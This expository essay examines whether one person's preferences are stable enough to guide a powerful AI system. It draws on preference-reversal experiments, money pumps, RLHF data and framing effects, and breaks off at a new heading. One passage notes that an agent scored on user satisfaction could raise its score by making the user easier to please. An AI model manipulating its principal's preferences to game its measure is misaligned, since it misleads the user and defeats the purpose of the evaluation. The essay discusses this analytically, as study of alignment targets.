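# Whether One Person's Preferences Are Stable Enough to Guide a Powerful AI System

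## One person's wishes as the goal of an AI system

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, or as their values require. It includes both the technical problem of getting a system to pursue a chosen goal and the problem of choosing that goal. An *alignment target* is whatever developers build a system to serve, such as a person's instructions or preferences, or the values of a whole society.

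One possible goal for an AI system is to satisfy a single person's wishes. This seems natural because people expect a tool to do what its owner wants, but it assumes that the owner wants something definite. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have collected evidence against that assumption. People rank the same two options differently depending on how they are asked, they predict their own feelings badly, and experience changes what they care about. How much this evidence counts against using one person's wishes depends on what the goal is needed for and how the alternatives compare.

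### Targets and principals

A phrase such as "do what she wants" has to be made more specific before it can serve as a target. *How to specify an alignment target* describes three steps: a high-level idea, a detailed specification that other people can read and dispute, and an encoding that a training process can use. Unstable wishes start to cause trouble when somebody has to ask people questions and record their answers, which has usually happened by the third step.

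A *principal* is a person on whose behalf an AI system acts. The word comes from economics, where a principal hands decisions to an agent who may know more than she does and want different things, as LaCroix (2026) explains in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. Employers have this relationship with employees, as shareholders do with managers. LaCroix adds that an AI agent has no inherent values and pursues what people programmed it to pursue, so its aims can conflict with the principal's simply because nobody wrote the principal's aims down completely.

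Most deployed systems have several principals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists three: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the users. A *single-principal target* is the simpler case in which one person's wishes determine what the system should do.

Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September 2026, comes close to being a powerful AI system guided by one person's wishes. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that Muse takes a goal from a user, draws up a plan, and then opens a browser, fills out forms and negotiates for that user. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". In *The Future is for Everyone*, he makes the political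 argument that people pursuing their own aspirations have driven most human progress, and that concentrating superintelligence in a few institutions would be the more dangerous course. Muse handles schedules and shopping, but a successor with authority over the same person's savings, house and medical paperwork, acting for months between conversations, would be such a system.

"What the person wants" can still mean several things. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six possible targets for an AI system, and later writers still use his list. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is one work that draws on it. The differences between the six targets become clear only when they are applied to a case, such as a user telling an agent to cancel a gym membership.

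- Instructions: the agent does what the user says. It cancels, and the user pays a cancellation fee larger than the dues left on the contract.
- Intentions: the agent does what the user means. The user means to save money, so the agent lets the contract run out.
- Revealed preferences: the agent does what the user's behaviour implies. The user has not visited the gym for a year, so the agent would have cancelled long ago, unasked.
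- Informed preferences: the agent does what the user would want if rational and well informed. The user's employer has started to refund gym dues, and on hearing this the user would keep the membership.
- Interests: the agent does what is good for the user, objectively speaking. The user's doctor has urged more exercise, so the membership stays.
- Values: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or the society defines that. It does not escape the fee by telling the gym that the user has moved abroad.

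An AI system could be guided by a person's literal instructions, her behaviour or her informed preferences, but each has known problems. Literal instructions can produce results the person didn't want, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and his food did too. Behaviour is ambiguous evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that observed choices alone cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that a person is trying to frustrate her own preferences. Nobody can observe informed preferences, so someone has to work them out with a theory of what counts as better information and better reasoning.

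A single-principal target can use a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences or informed preferences, because these depend on what that person says, means, does or would want. Writers on the subject call following one person's instructions and intentions personal intent alignment. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes coherent extrapolated volition, which extends informed preferences to everyone alive. Interests and values also depend on a standard that the person's wishes do not settle.

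### What a preference must be like to serve as a goal

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, whether the person shows it in choices, states it in words or holds it on reflection. A system that acts for years, in situations the person was never asked about, needs many of these rankings, and they have to be consistent with each other.

The person's preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If one option also came with a slightly nicer flat, an indifferent person would choose it, but this person would remain just as torn.

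The rankings must also be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. They must stay the same under every *elicitation method*, meaning every way of asking (choosing, pricing, rating, ranking), and under every wording that describes the same outcomes. They must last at least as long as the system acts on them.

When rankings are complete and transitive, numbers can stand in for them. Take three pizza toppings and a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and onions to mushrooms. Assign onions 3, pineapple 2 and mushrooms 1. This assignment is a *utility function*, usually written u, and a system can serve the person by picking whatever has the highest u. Only the order matters so far, and 100, 2 and 1 would do as well. (If the options include gambles, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern adds further conditions, and the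 sizes of the gaps then carry meaning too.)

Suppose one ranking changes, as in Arbital's example, so that the person prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(onions) > u(pineapple) > u(mushrooms) > u(onions), which makes u(onions) larger than itself. A system ordered to bring the best topping can't do so, because the person would prefer another topping to whichever one it brings. If the person starts with onions and pays ten cents per swap, they would move to mushrooms, then to pineapple, then back to onions, spending thirty cents to end up with the topping they already had.

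Arbital treats circular preferences as realistic, since an experimenter can pick three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. But a person whose preferences among pizza toppings are circular still firmly prefers unpoisoned pizza to poisoned pizza. Many of the person's other preferences are unaffected, although no utility function can represent the circular ones.

### Fixed rankings, imperfect reports

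Even a person with a perfectly good ranking sometimes gives the wrong answer, through haste or a slip of the finger. The usual way to allow for this is a *random utility model*, in which the person has a fixed ranking but reports it with chance errors. For two options its most common version, the Bradley-Terry form, is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

where P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A. The formula follows from a rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common model of choice in alignment work, by which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. With two options that probability is exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))), and dividing top and bottom by exp(u(A)) gives the line above.

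Suppose u(A) is 2 and u(B) is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, P is 1/1.37, or 0.73. The person has no doubt about preferring A and never changes their mind, but still picks B 27 percent of the time. If they answer the same question twice, with independent errors, the two answers will differ 39 percent of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). So a high rate of changed answers does not by itself show that somebody lacks a stable preference. Under this model, repeating the question would also reveal the preference, since the majority of 25 independent answers would favour A more than 99 percent of the time.

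This fix depends on the model being right. Suppose a person's preferences follow the pizza circle, and they pick the preferred topping in each pair 73 percent of the time. The utilities that best fit those answers are all equal, so the model treats the person as indifferent and predicts a coin toss on every pair, even though their choices follow a regular pattern.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, commonly uses this formula. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns a *reward function*, which assigns each output a numerical score, so that the formula makes those picks probable. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that score highly.

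Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) loses some information about people's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that raters must generally pick the better of two outputs and may not call them incomparable, so the data look complete even if the raters' preferences are not. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment the same as a passing taste. RLHF is also an imperfect example of serving one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers normally pool the answers of many raters, who judge whether an output is helpful or harmless rather than what they want for themselves.

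### Four kinds of instability

Suppose a user asks her agent in March to plan a retirement in Lisbon, and in June to plan one in Oslo. She may have tapped the wrong line on a screen. The agent's question may have mentioned sunshine in March and hospitals in June. She may have lived through a heat wave in between and changed her mind. Or the agent may have influenced her by showing her flats in Norway all spring. Each case calls for a different response, but the record of her answers looks the same in all four.

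The wrong tap is chance error, which the random utility model describes and which asking again will correct.

In the sunshine and hospitals example, the answer depends on the question, so asking again does not help. If she reliably says Lisbon to one wording and Oslo to the other, repeating the questions will confirm both answers without resolving the conflict. She may have had no ranking before anybody asked. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies because a reply seems called for. A *constructed preference* is one that the person forms while answering rather than recalls from memory. The two should be treated differently. A non-attitude carries almost no information, and in comparison data it can look just like indifference. A constructed preference may come from careful thought, as when someone considers her own funeral for the first time, but it also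 depends on what is at hand, including the wording of the question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats construction as the normal case and holds that interaction creates preferences as well as revealing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that people compute preferences from their reasons and values, which would make those reasons and values the better place to look for stability.

The heat wave example shows preferences changing over time. People's preferences can drift, or change as they learn new facts, adapt to what is available, and reflect. People also sometimes deliberately change their tastes, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it more. Many of these changes are improvements by the person's own standards, so a system that held her to her March answer would serve her badly. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that alignment methods should follow legitimate changes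 in moral reasoning and ignore those that come from lapses of attention or bias. It also argues that common methods largely neglect change over time.

A system's actions can also alter the preferences by which people later judge it, which Großmann calls performative target shift. This differs from ordinary preference change because the system may benefit from it. If its score rises whenever the user is satisfied, it can raise the score by finding her a better flat or by making her easier to please. *Constructive Alignment* observes that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish between the two.

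### The argument against one person's wishes

These materials suggest an argument for preferring some other target:

1. A good alignment target settles what the system should do, and settles it for long enough to act on.
2. One person's wishes often fail to do this.
3. Values that a population holds in common do it better.
4. So one person's wishes are a worse target than shared values.

This argument is a reconstruction, as no single source seems to state all of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closest, judging that preferences that vary with context, over time and with other people can hardly serve as a coherent target. But they reach a different conclusion, that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should agree on. They criticize adding up everyone's preferences as much as matching one person's.

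The first premise is easy to overstate, because a target need not settle every question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people usually know how to weigh cost against quality in narrow matters such as groceries or travel planning, and that a numerical score may work well enough there. When someone has no preference, a system that leaves the choice open may serve her better than one with an answer for every question. The second premise contains the word "often", and experiments are needed to establish how often. The kind of instability they find also matters, since chance error alone would hardly support the conclusion.

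The third premise needs its own evidence, because showing that individuals' preferences are unstable doesn't show that a group's are stable. Pooling many answers can cancel chance errors, and opinion panels give some support for this. But pooling can also create instability. Suppose three people each have a transitive ranking of the toppings. Ann's order is onions, pineapple, mushrooms. Ben's is pineapple, mushrooms, onions. Cara's is mushrooms, onions, pineapple. By two votes to one, the group prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The group's preferences are circular even though no member's are, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

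Instead of voting, one could add up people's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x). One condition is that every person has a utility function. Anyone who accepts the second premise on the grounds that individuals lack utility functions therefore cannot use Harsanyi's result to build the shared target.

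If shared values are whatever everyone already agrees on, LaCroix argues, they shrink as the number of people grows, until only words like justice and welfare remain, which are too coarse to tell a system what to do. Großmann adds that common values also change, citing views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were widespread some decades ago and may no longer be acceptable. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), merging conflicting judgements into one collective preference settles the trade-offs between them without showing how. None of this refutes the third premise, since some shared values, such as the agreement that murder is wrong, have surely lasted longer than many of one person's preferences. But a fair comparison has to ask the individual and the group the same kind of question, rather than compare a society's broad principles with one person's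 choice between two flats.

An agent that acts on a single answer from the person in the worked example will get her ranking wrong 27 times in 100, and how much that matters depends on what the agent can do. A wrong lunch order does little harm, but if the agent sells her house by mistake, she may never get it back, and a few more questions beforehand would have taken little time. Askell and Carlsmith do not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when a user asks for them. Such an error would matter most if it were built into the system's alignment target. *How to specify an alignment target* describes a developer who revises the target with each new model until one model is too capable for the old methods to correct, which makes the last target permanent. If that target were one person's wishes, the system would keep following the wishes she expressed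 when she was last asked, including any effect the question's wording had on her answer.

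## Gamblers who choose one bet and put a higher price on the other

Choosing between two options and pricing each of them should reveal the same ranking. Someone who prefers a bicycle to a guitar should take the bicycle when offered either, and should also want more money to give up the bicycle than the guitar. A *preference reversal* happens when a person ranks two options in opposite orders under two elicitation methods.

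The best-known preference reversals involve gambling. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between a bet with a good chance of a modest win and one with a small chance of a large win, and later to bid for each separately. People who chose the bet with the better odds of winning often bid more for the other. The participants were students in a laboratory, playing for little or nothing, so the two psychologists next tested gamblers who were risking their own money.

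### A game at the Four Queens

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, set up a game on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and a computer screen. Each player bought 250 chips and chose what a chip was worth, from 5 cents to $5, though nobody chose more than 25 cents. Games lasted one to four hours, and 44 people completed 53 of them over ten weeks. The players included a chemist, a sheep rancher, a mathematician and seven Las Vegas dealers. The largest loss was $82.75.

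In the first half of the game, players saw bets in pairs and chose one from each pair to play. This was one of the pairs:

- Safer bet: 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24.
- Long shot: 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5.

The safer bet is worth (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips on average, and the long shot is worth (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips as well. A player could sensibly prefer either.

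In the second half, the dealer showed each bet alone, told the player he owned it, and asked for the smallest number of chips he would sell it for. A spin of the wheel then produced a random offer. If the offer matched or beat the player's price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, he played it. Under this rule, the player does best by naming his true value. Suppose a bet is worth 9 chips to him. If he asks for 12 and the offer is 11, he has to play the bet when he could have had 11 chips. If he asks for 6 and the offer is 7, he sells the bet for 2 chips less than it is worth to him.

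The results for these favourable bets were as follows.

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 44 | 185 | 229 |
| Chose the long shot | 25 | 230 | 255 |

Players chose the safer bet in 229 of 484 cases, and in 185 of those (81 percent) the same player put a higher price on the long shot. When players chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher in only 25 of 255 cases (10 percent). Among the 33 players for whom both rates could be worked out, 28 reversed at a higher rate after choosing the safer bet than after choosing the long shot.

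Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, 79 chips in this example, and adjust it downward for the poor odds, but not far enough. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting number, so they give the odds more weight.

The game also included unfavourable bets, to test whether the reversals arose simply because players asked high prices, out of a bargaining habit or because they wanted to keep the bets and play them. These bets were mirror images of the favourable ones, with wins and losses exchanged, and players named what they would pay to be rid of each. Anyone who overvalued bets in general would have offered too little to escape the one with the big possible loss, which would have made a reversal less likely. Yet in 85 of the 112 cases (76 percent) where players chose the bet with the big possible loss, they then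 reversed by offering more to escape it than to escape the other. The evidence from unfavourable bets is somewhat weaker, because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out 182 of the 530 pairs, those in which a player priced one bet as good and the other as bad or gave one of them a price of zero.

### Attempts to explain the reversals away

Economists had reason to hope the finding was wrong. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) wrote that the finding, taken at face value, suggests that no optimisation of any kind lies behind even the simplest human choices. They said their experiments were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate the reversals or at least greatly reduce them. The reversals persisted, and many later experiments reproduced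 them.

The two kinds of reversal occurred 185 and 25 times. Chance error, the most natural remaining explanation, should produce both kinds equally often if slips are equally common in choosing and pricing, whatever share of players really prefers the safer bet. This is because, under a random utility model, each player has a fixed ranking and sometimes slips, so a reversal requires exactly one slip, either in the choice or in the prices.

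Slips might be more common in one task than in the other, but the rates would have to be strange. Players priced the safer bet higher in only 69 of 484 cases, or 14.3 percent. If prices reflect the true ranking more often than not, players truly preferred the safer bet in at most 14.3 percent of cases. Yet they chose it in 47.3 percent. Writing e for the error rate in choosing, and taking the most favourable case in which every price is right,

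0.143 × (1 − e) + 0.857 × e = 0.473,

which gives e = 0.46. The players would have been choosing hardly better than by tossing a coin, and any errors in the prices push e higher still. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that no reasonable error rate could produce their results. However, they never put the same question to a player twice, so they couldn't show that the choices were steadier than coin tosses.

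This gap leaves room for a serious counter-claim by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010). In *Preference Reversals*, they re-examined existing data and found that payment schemes that reward truthful answers bring prices and choices closer together. They concluded that under those schemes, a model of stable preferences with errors fits the data as well as any model could.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, supplied the missing repetitions. Their main experiment had 184 participants at the University of Warwick. The safer bet was an 80 percent chance of £12, and the long shot was a 25 percent chance of £50. Participants chose between the two bets eight times during a long session. They also chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, four times for each sum. These choices imply a price for each bet, since someone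 who prefers a bet to £7 but prefers £8 to the bet values it at about £7.50. Finally, participants stated the value of each bet directly four times, under a payment rule like the one used in Las Vegas.

With prices inferred from choices, only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. With prices stated directly, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. Of those 117, 102 had chosen the safer bet all eight times. Someone who chose wrongly 46 percent of the time would do that by accident about twice in a thousand tries. Of the 102, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay. Berg and colleagues may be right about the older data, and the Warwick participants knew that any single answer had only a small chance of counting for money. But people who had one fixed ranking and sometimes made errors could not easily make eight identical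 choices that contradict the median of their four prices.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) had earlier distinguished three causes of these reversals. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at 6 and the long shot at 9, and is then offered a sure 7.50 against each. If she takes the long shot over 7.50, and 7.50 over the safer bet, her choices are circular, because she also chose the safer bet over the long shot. If she takes 7.50 over the long shot, she had priced the long shot too high. If she takes the safer bet over 7.50, she had priced that bet too low. According to Loomes and Pogrebna, Tversky and his colleagues attributed most reversals to overpriced long shots, some to underpriced safer bets, and perhaps 5 to 10 percent to circular choices. The Warwick participants also overpriced the long shot, valuing it at £18.32 on average when asked directly and at £6.55 going by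 their choices. But they slightly overpriced the safer bet too (£8.87 against £8.18), rather than underpricing it.

Calling the long shots "overpriced" assumes that the choices are the correct answer, which Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say. Each method gave orderly answers on its own. The people who named the highest prices for one long shot also tended to do so for a second, with a rank correlation of 0.915 (1 would mean that the two lists put everyone in the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated). But the correlation between the stated price of a long shot and the price implied by the same person's choices about that bet was 0.165. Asking more questions of either kind would therefore make two different rankings more precise without making them agree. This undermines the idea that a person has one ranking of such bets that any competent question will find. There was still a good deal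 of order in people's preferences, since most people's choices were consistent with each other.

### A money pump

A person whose choices conflict with her prices can lose money through a series of trades, each of which she accepts. Suppose Dana prices the long shot at 9 chips and the safer bet at 6, but prefers the safer bet when choosing between them. A trader sells her the long shot for 9, swaps it for the safer bet, and then buys the safer bet back for 6. Dana now has no bet and 3 chips fewer than when she started, and the trader can begin again. Economists call this sequence of trades a *money pump*.

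The pizza customer who paid ten cents a swap lost money because her choices ran in a circle. Dana's choices may be transitive, but she loses because the trader uses her prices for two of the steps and her choice for the third. The pump also works only if she will buy a bet at the price at which she would sell it. If she would pay only 5 chips for a bet she would not sell for less than 9, the first trade never happens. She must also not notice what is happening, which gets less likely with every round.

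This loss can also happen without a dishonest trader. Suppose Dana tells her AI agent to buy anything on sale at her stated value, swap one thing for another she has said she prefers, and sell anything that will fetch her stated value. Each of the three transactions follows her wishes, but together they cost her 3 chips.

The agent could avoid this loop by sticking to one method, but somebody has to pick the method. Dana gets the long shot if the agent goes by her prices and the safer bet if it goes by her choices. There is some reason to use choices, since they were fairly consistent at Warwick and resemble what the agent will be doing for her.

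*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment close to Dana's situation, except that it compared choices with written instructions instead of prices. In it, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them later. They then made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 percent of the new choices when given only a person's earlier choices, and 71 percent when given only the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. Instructions worked better for about a quarter of participants. Participants could not tell which method suited them, and they handed their decisions to the better of the two agents no more often than chance.

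Ellis and Huang scored both agents against further choices, which favored the agent that learned from choices because it was trained and tested with the same elicitation method. The Warwick results suggest that people's earlier choices would have been a much worse guide to the prices they would put on the lotteries.

### Markets, practice and decisions made once

Economists usually reply that reversals come from inexperience. Chu and Chu (1990) ran money pumps on people who reversed, and these people largely stopped reversing after losing money for a few rounds. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used repeated auctions in which the second-best bid set the price, so nobody could gain by misstating a value. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five rounds, people's bids generally agreed with their choices,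 and the two kinds of reversal were about equally common.

Charles Plott, who had set out to discredit the original finding with Grether, later proposed a theory to fit such results. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis* (1996), people have consistent preferences but don't know them at first. Their early answers are impulsive, and they find out what they want through practice, real stakes and feedback. If this is right, one person's wishes could still serve as an alignment target, provided somebody asks for them under those conditions.

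Cox and Grether also had people price bets individually, outside any auction. Their results started out much like the bidders' but differed by the fifth round. At Warwick, 117 people were still reversing after four rounds of pricing without any market. Repetition alone therefore does not seem to explain the auction's effect, and the auction must add something. People may learn what a bet is worth to them by losing a good one at a bad price. But in an auction they also see what other people will pay. If Dana's bid for the long shot falls from 9 to 6 over five rounds, she may have discovered her own preference or picked up the going price, and her bids would look the same in both cases.

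At best, the reply applies only to repeated decisions. Dana buys groceries every week, notices when she has paid too much for something she doesn't like, and adjusts. An agent that shops for her can learn from her later, better-informed answers. But she will probably sell her parents' house only once, and choose a country to retire to once or twice. She can't learn from repeated rounds of either decision, and the consequences arrive too late for her to correct her answer. For such decisions, Plott's hypothesis implies at most that Dana has a preference that nobody, including her, has discovered yet. An agent that asked her for a price would get a first-round answer, the kind in which the reversals appear.

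As a modest remedy, an agent that has both of Dana's answers can still show her that they conflict before it does anything irreversible. She may then settle the matter by thinking about it, but the gambling experiments don't show that she would reach the answer she would have learned through practice.

### Ratings and rankings in AI training

Developers who train chatbots on human judgements face a similar choice between asking people to rate each answer by itself and asking them which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on comparisons as common practice, with ratings often kept as additional information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites preference reversals as one reason to doubt that such data record preferences people already hold.

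The first direct test, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), used models that are now old. It collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual answers by Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and separately collected pairwise comparisons of the same answers, with "equal" allowed. It then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison. In 500 pairs judged by people, the two methods agreed only 40.6 percent of the time.

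That number is weaker evidence of preference reversal than it seems. In 45 percent of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods named opposite winners in only 14.2 percent. The ratings also came from one group of 13 people and the comparisons from another group of 13, so the individuals may not have contradicted themselves. When Bansal and colleagues measured how well people agreed with one another, they gave half credit where only one side said "equal". Scored that way, ratings and comparisons agreed 63 percent of the time, and a fourth person doing comparisons agreed with the verdict of three others 62.7 percent of the time. By these figures, changing the method lowered agreement little more than changing the person did, although the ratings and comparisons were each pooled from three people and so should have agreed somewhat better than that.

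Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference system, the answers picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1 percent of the time, and those picked by the ratings-trained model won 39.2 percent. When people rated the answers instead, those picked by the ratings-trained model did slightly better. A developer who tests with the same method used in training will tend to conclude that the method works well, much as the Ellis and Huang experiment favoured the agent that learned from choices.

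Later studies of AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters, avoid the problem of separate groups because one model can do both tasks. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that on a five-point scale, GPT-4o's ratings conflicted with its own comparisons in 27.5 percent of cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, the figure was 39.7 percent. Some of these conflicts occur because the scale is coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave both answers the same rating in 67 percent of pairs, but usually picked a winner when it had to compare them directly. This is consistent with the many ties in Bansal's data. Picking a winner between two equally rated answers is a much milder inconsistency than picking the one rated lower.

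But comparison isn't always the safer method. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distracting features to answers and found that AI judges changed their verdict in about 35 percent of comparisons but only 9 percent of ratings. All of these figures describe language models, so they can't replace evidence about people.

The best recent evidence about people compares what individuals say they want with what they rate highly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who first stated how much seven qualities of a chatbot answer, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them, and then rated answers from 21 models. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other users perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a measure of that quality computed from the text. Concrete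 requests were more informative about ratings. When someone's written comments asked for brevity, even in a previous conversation, longer answers gained less in that person's ratings. So some of the apparent conflict between words and ratings comes from asking in terms too abstract to compare with an actual answer, and a more concrete question can reduce it.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) applies pricing to chatbot training. Whitfill and Slocum object that a comparison between two answers doesn't show how much better the winner is, so correcting a dangerous medical error counts the same as fixing a spelling mistake. They prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer. They instead asked people what they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements.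 Because each price applies to the difference between two answers seen together, nobody can choose one answer and separately put a higher price on the other, as the Las Vegas players did. The sizes of the prices are less reliable, because the payments were hypothetical and the gambling experiments give reason to suspect that people attend to different things when they name a price than when they choose.

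Another response is to combine the two kinds of answer. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) develops a statistical method that uses both ratings and comparisons to update an estimate of each item's utility, so after some comparisons, a new rating of one item can change the estimated order of two others. This makes good use of scarce answers if ratings and comparisons are noisy reports of a single utility. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reviews older survey research, which found that ratings and comparisons perform similarly for overall preference but capture different aspects of it. Where they differ as sharply as the Warwick prices and choices did, a combined estimate would fall somewhere between the two rankings and might match neither what the person would choose nor what she would pay for.

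## One disease problem in two wordings

The gamblers in Las Vegas gave conflicting answers to two different questions, one about choosing and one about prices. People also give conflicting answers when a problem is reworded but its outcomes stay the same, which is called a *framing effect*.

The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at two North American universities to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

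| | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 200 people will be saved (72 percent chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be (28 percent) |
| Loss wording | 400 people will die (22 percent) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will (78 percent) |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so the two sure programmes are the same. The two risky programmes are also the same, since saving all 600 means nobody dies and saving nobody means 600 die. On average, the risky programme saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people, as many as the sure one. A student could reasonably prefer the sure or the risky programme, but should prefer the same one under both wordings.

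Chance error cannot explain the difference between the groups. In a random utility model, programmes with the same outcomes have the same utility, so the same share of each group should pick the risky one, however error-prone people are. But the share was 28 percent in one group and 78 percent in the other. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version.

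Perhaps those students were simply indifferent. Someone who cares only about the average number of deaths has no reason to prefer either programme, and loses nothing by letting the wording decide. There is some support for this in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset that includes the answers of over 2,000 people to the disease problem on a six-point scale. The average was 2.85 under the gain wording and 3.84 under the loss wording, where 3 means slightly favouring the sure programme and 4 slightly favouring the risky one. (An average can hide strong opinions on both sides.)

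But people also follow a frame when it costs them money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In the first, 84 percent took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87 percent took a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Seventy-three percent made both choices, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down would have given a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the options already combined, all 86 chose the better pair. So these people did have a firm preference, but splitting the problem into two decisions kept most of the first group from acting on it.

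### Gains, losses and a bent curve

Tversky and Kahneman explain the results with *prospect theory*, their account of how people evaluate risky options. In standard economic theory, people evaluate final outcomes, such as how many of the 600 survive. In prospect theory, they evaluate changes from a *reference point*, an outcome they treat as neutral. The word "saved" suggests a reference point where all 600 die, so each survivor counts as a gain. The word "die" suggests a reference point where everyone lives, so each death counts as a loss.

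The value people put on a change grows more slowly as the change gets bigger. Going from a gain of $10 to a gain of $20 feels like a bigger improvement than going from $110 to $120, and the same holds for losses. Saving 200 people therefore has more than a third of the value of saving 600, which favours the sure programme. But 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

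Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the formula that Tversky and Kahneman later fitted to people's choices between gambles. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Applied to lives, with the stated probabilities as weights, it gives:

- 200 saved for sure: 200^0.88 = 106
- 1/3 chance of 600 saved: 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 93
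- 400 deaths for sure: −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −439
- 2/3 chance of 600 deaths: 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 = −418

The sure programme has the higher value under the gain wording, and the risky one does under the loss wording. The bend in the curve is enough to produce this reversal. The factor 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Here it multiplies the values of both programmes equally, so it cannot change which is higher, although loss aversion is often given as the cause of this framing effect.

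### Forty years of repetitions

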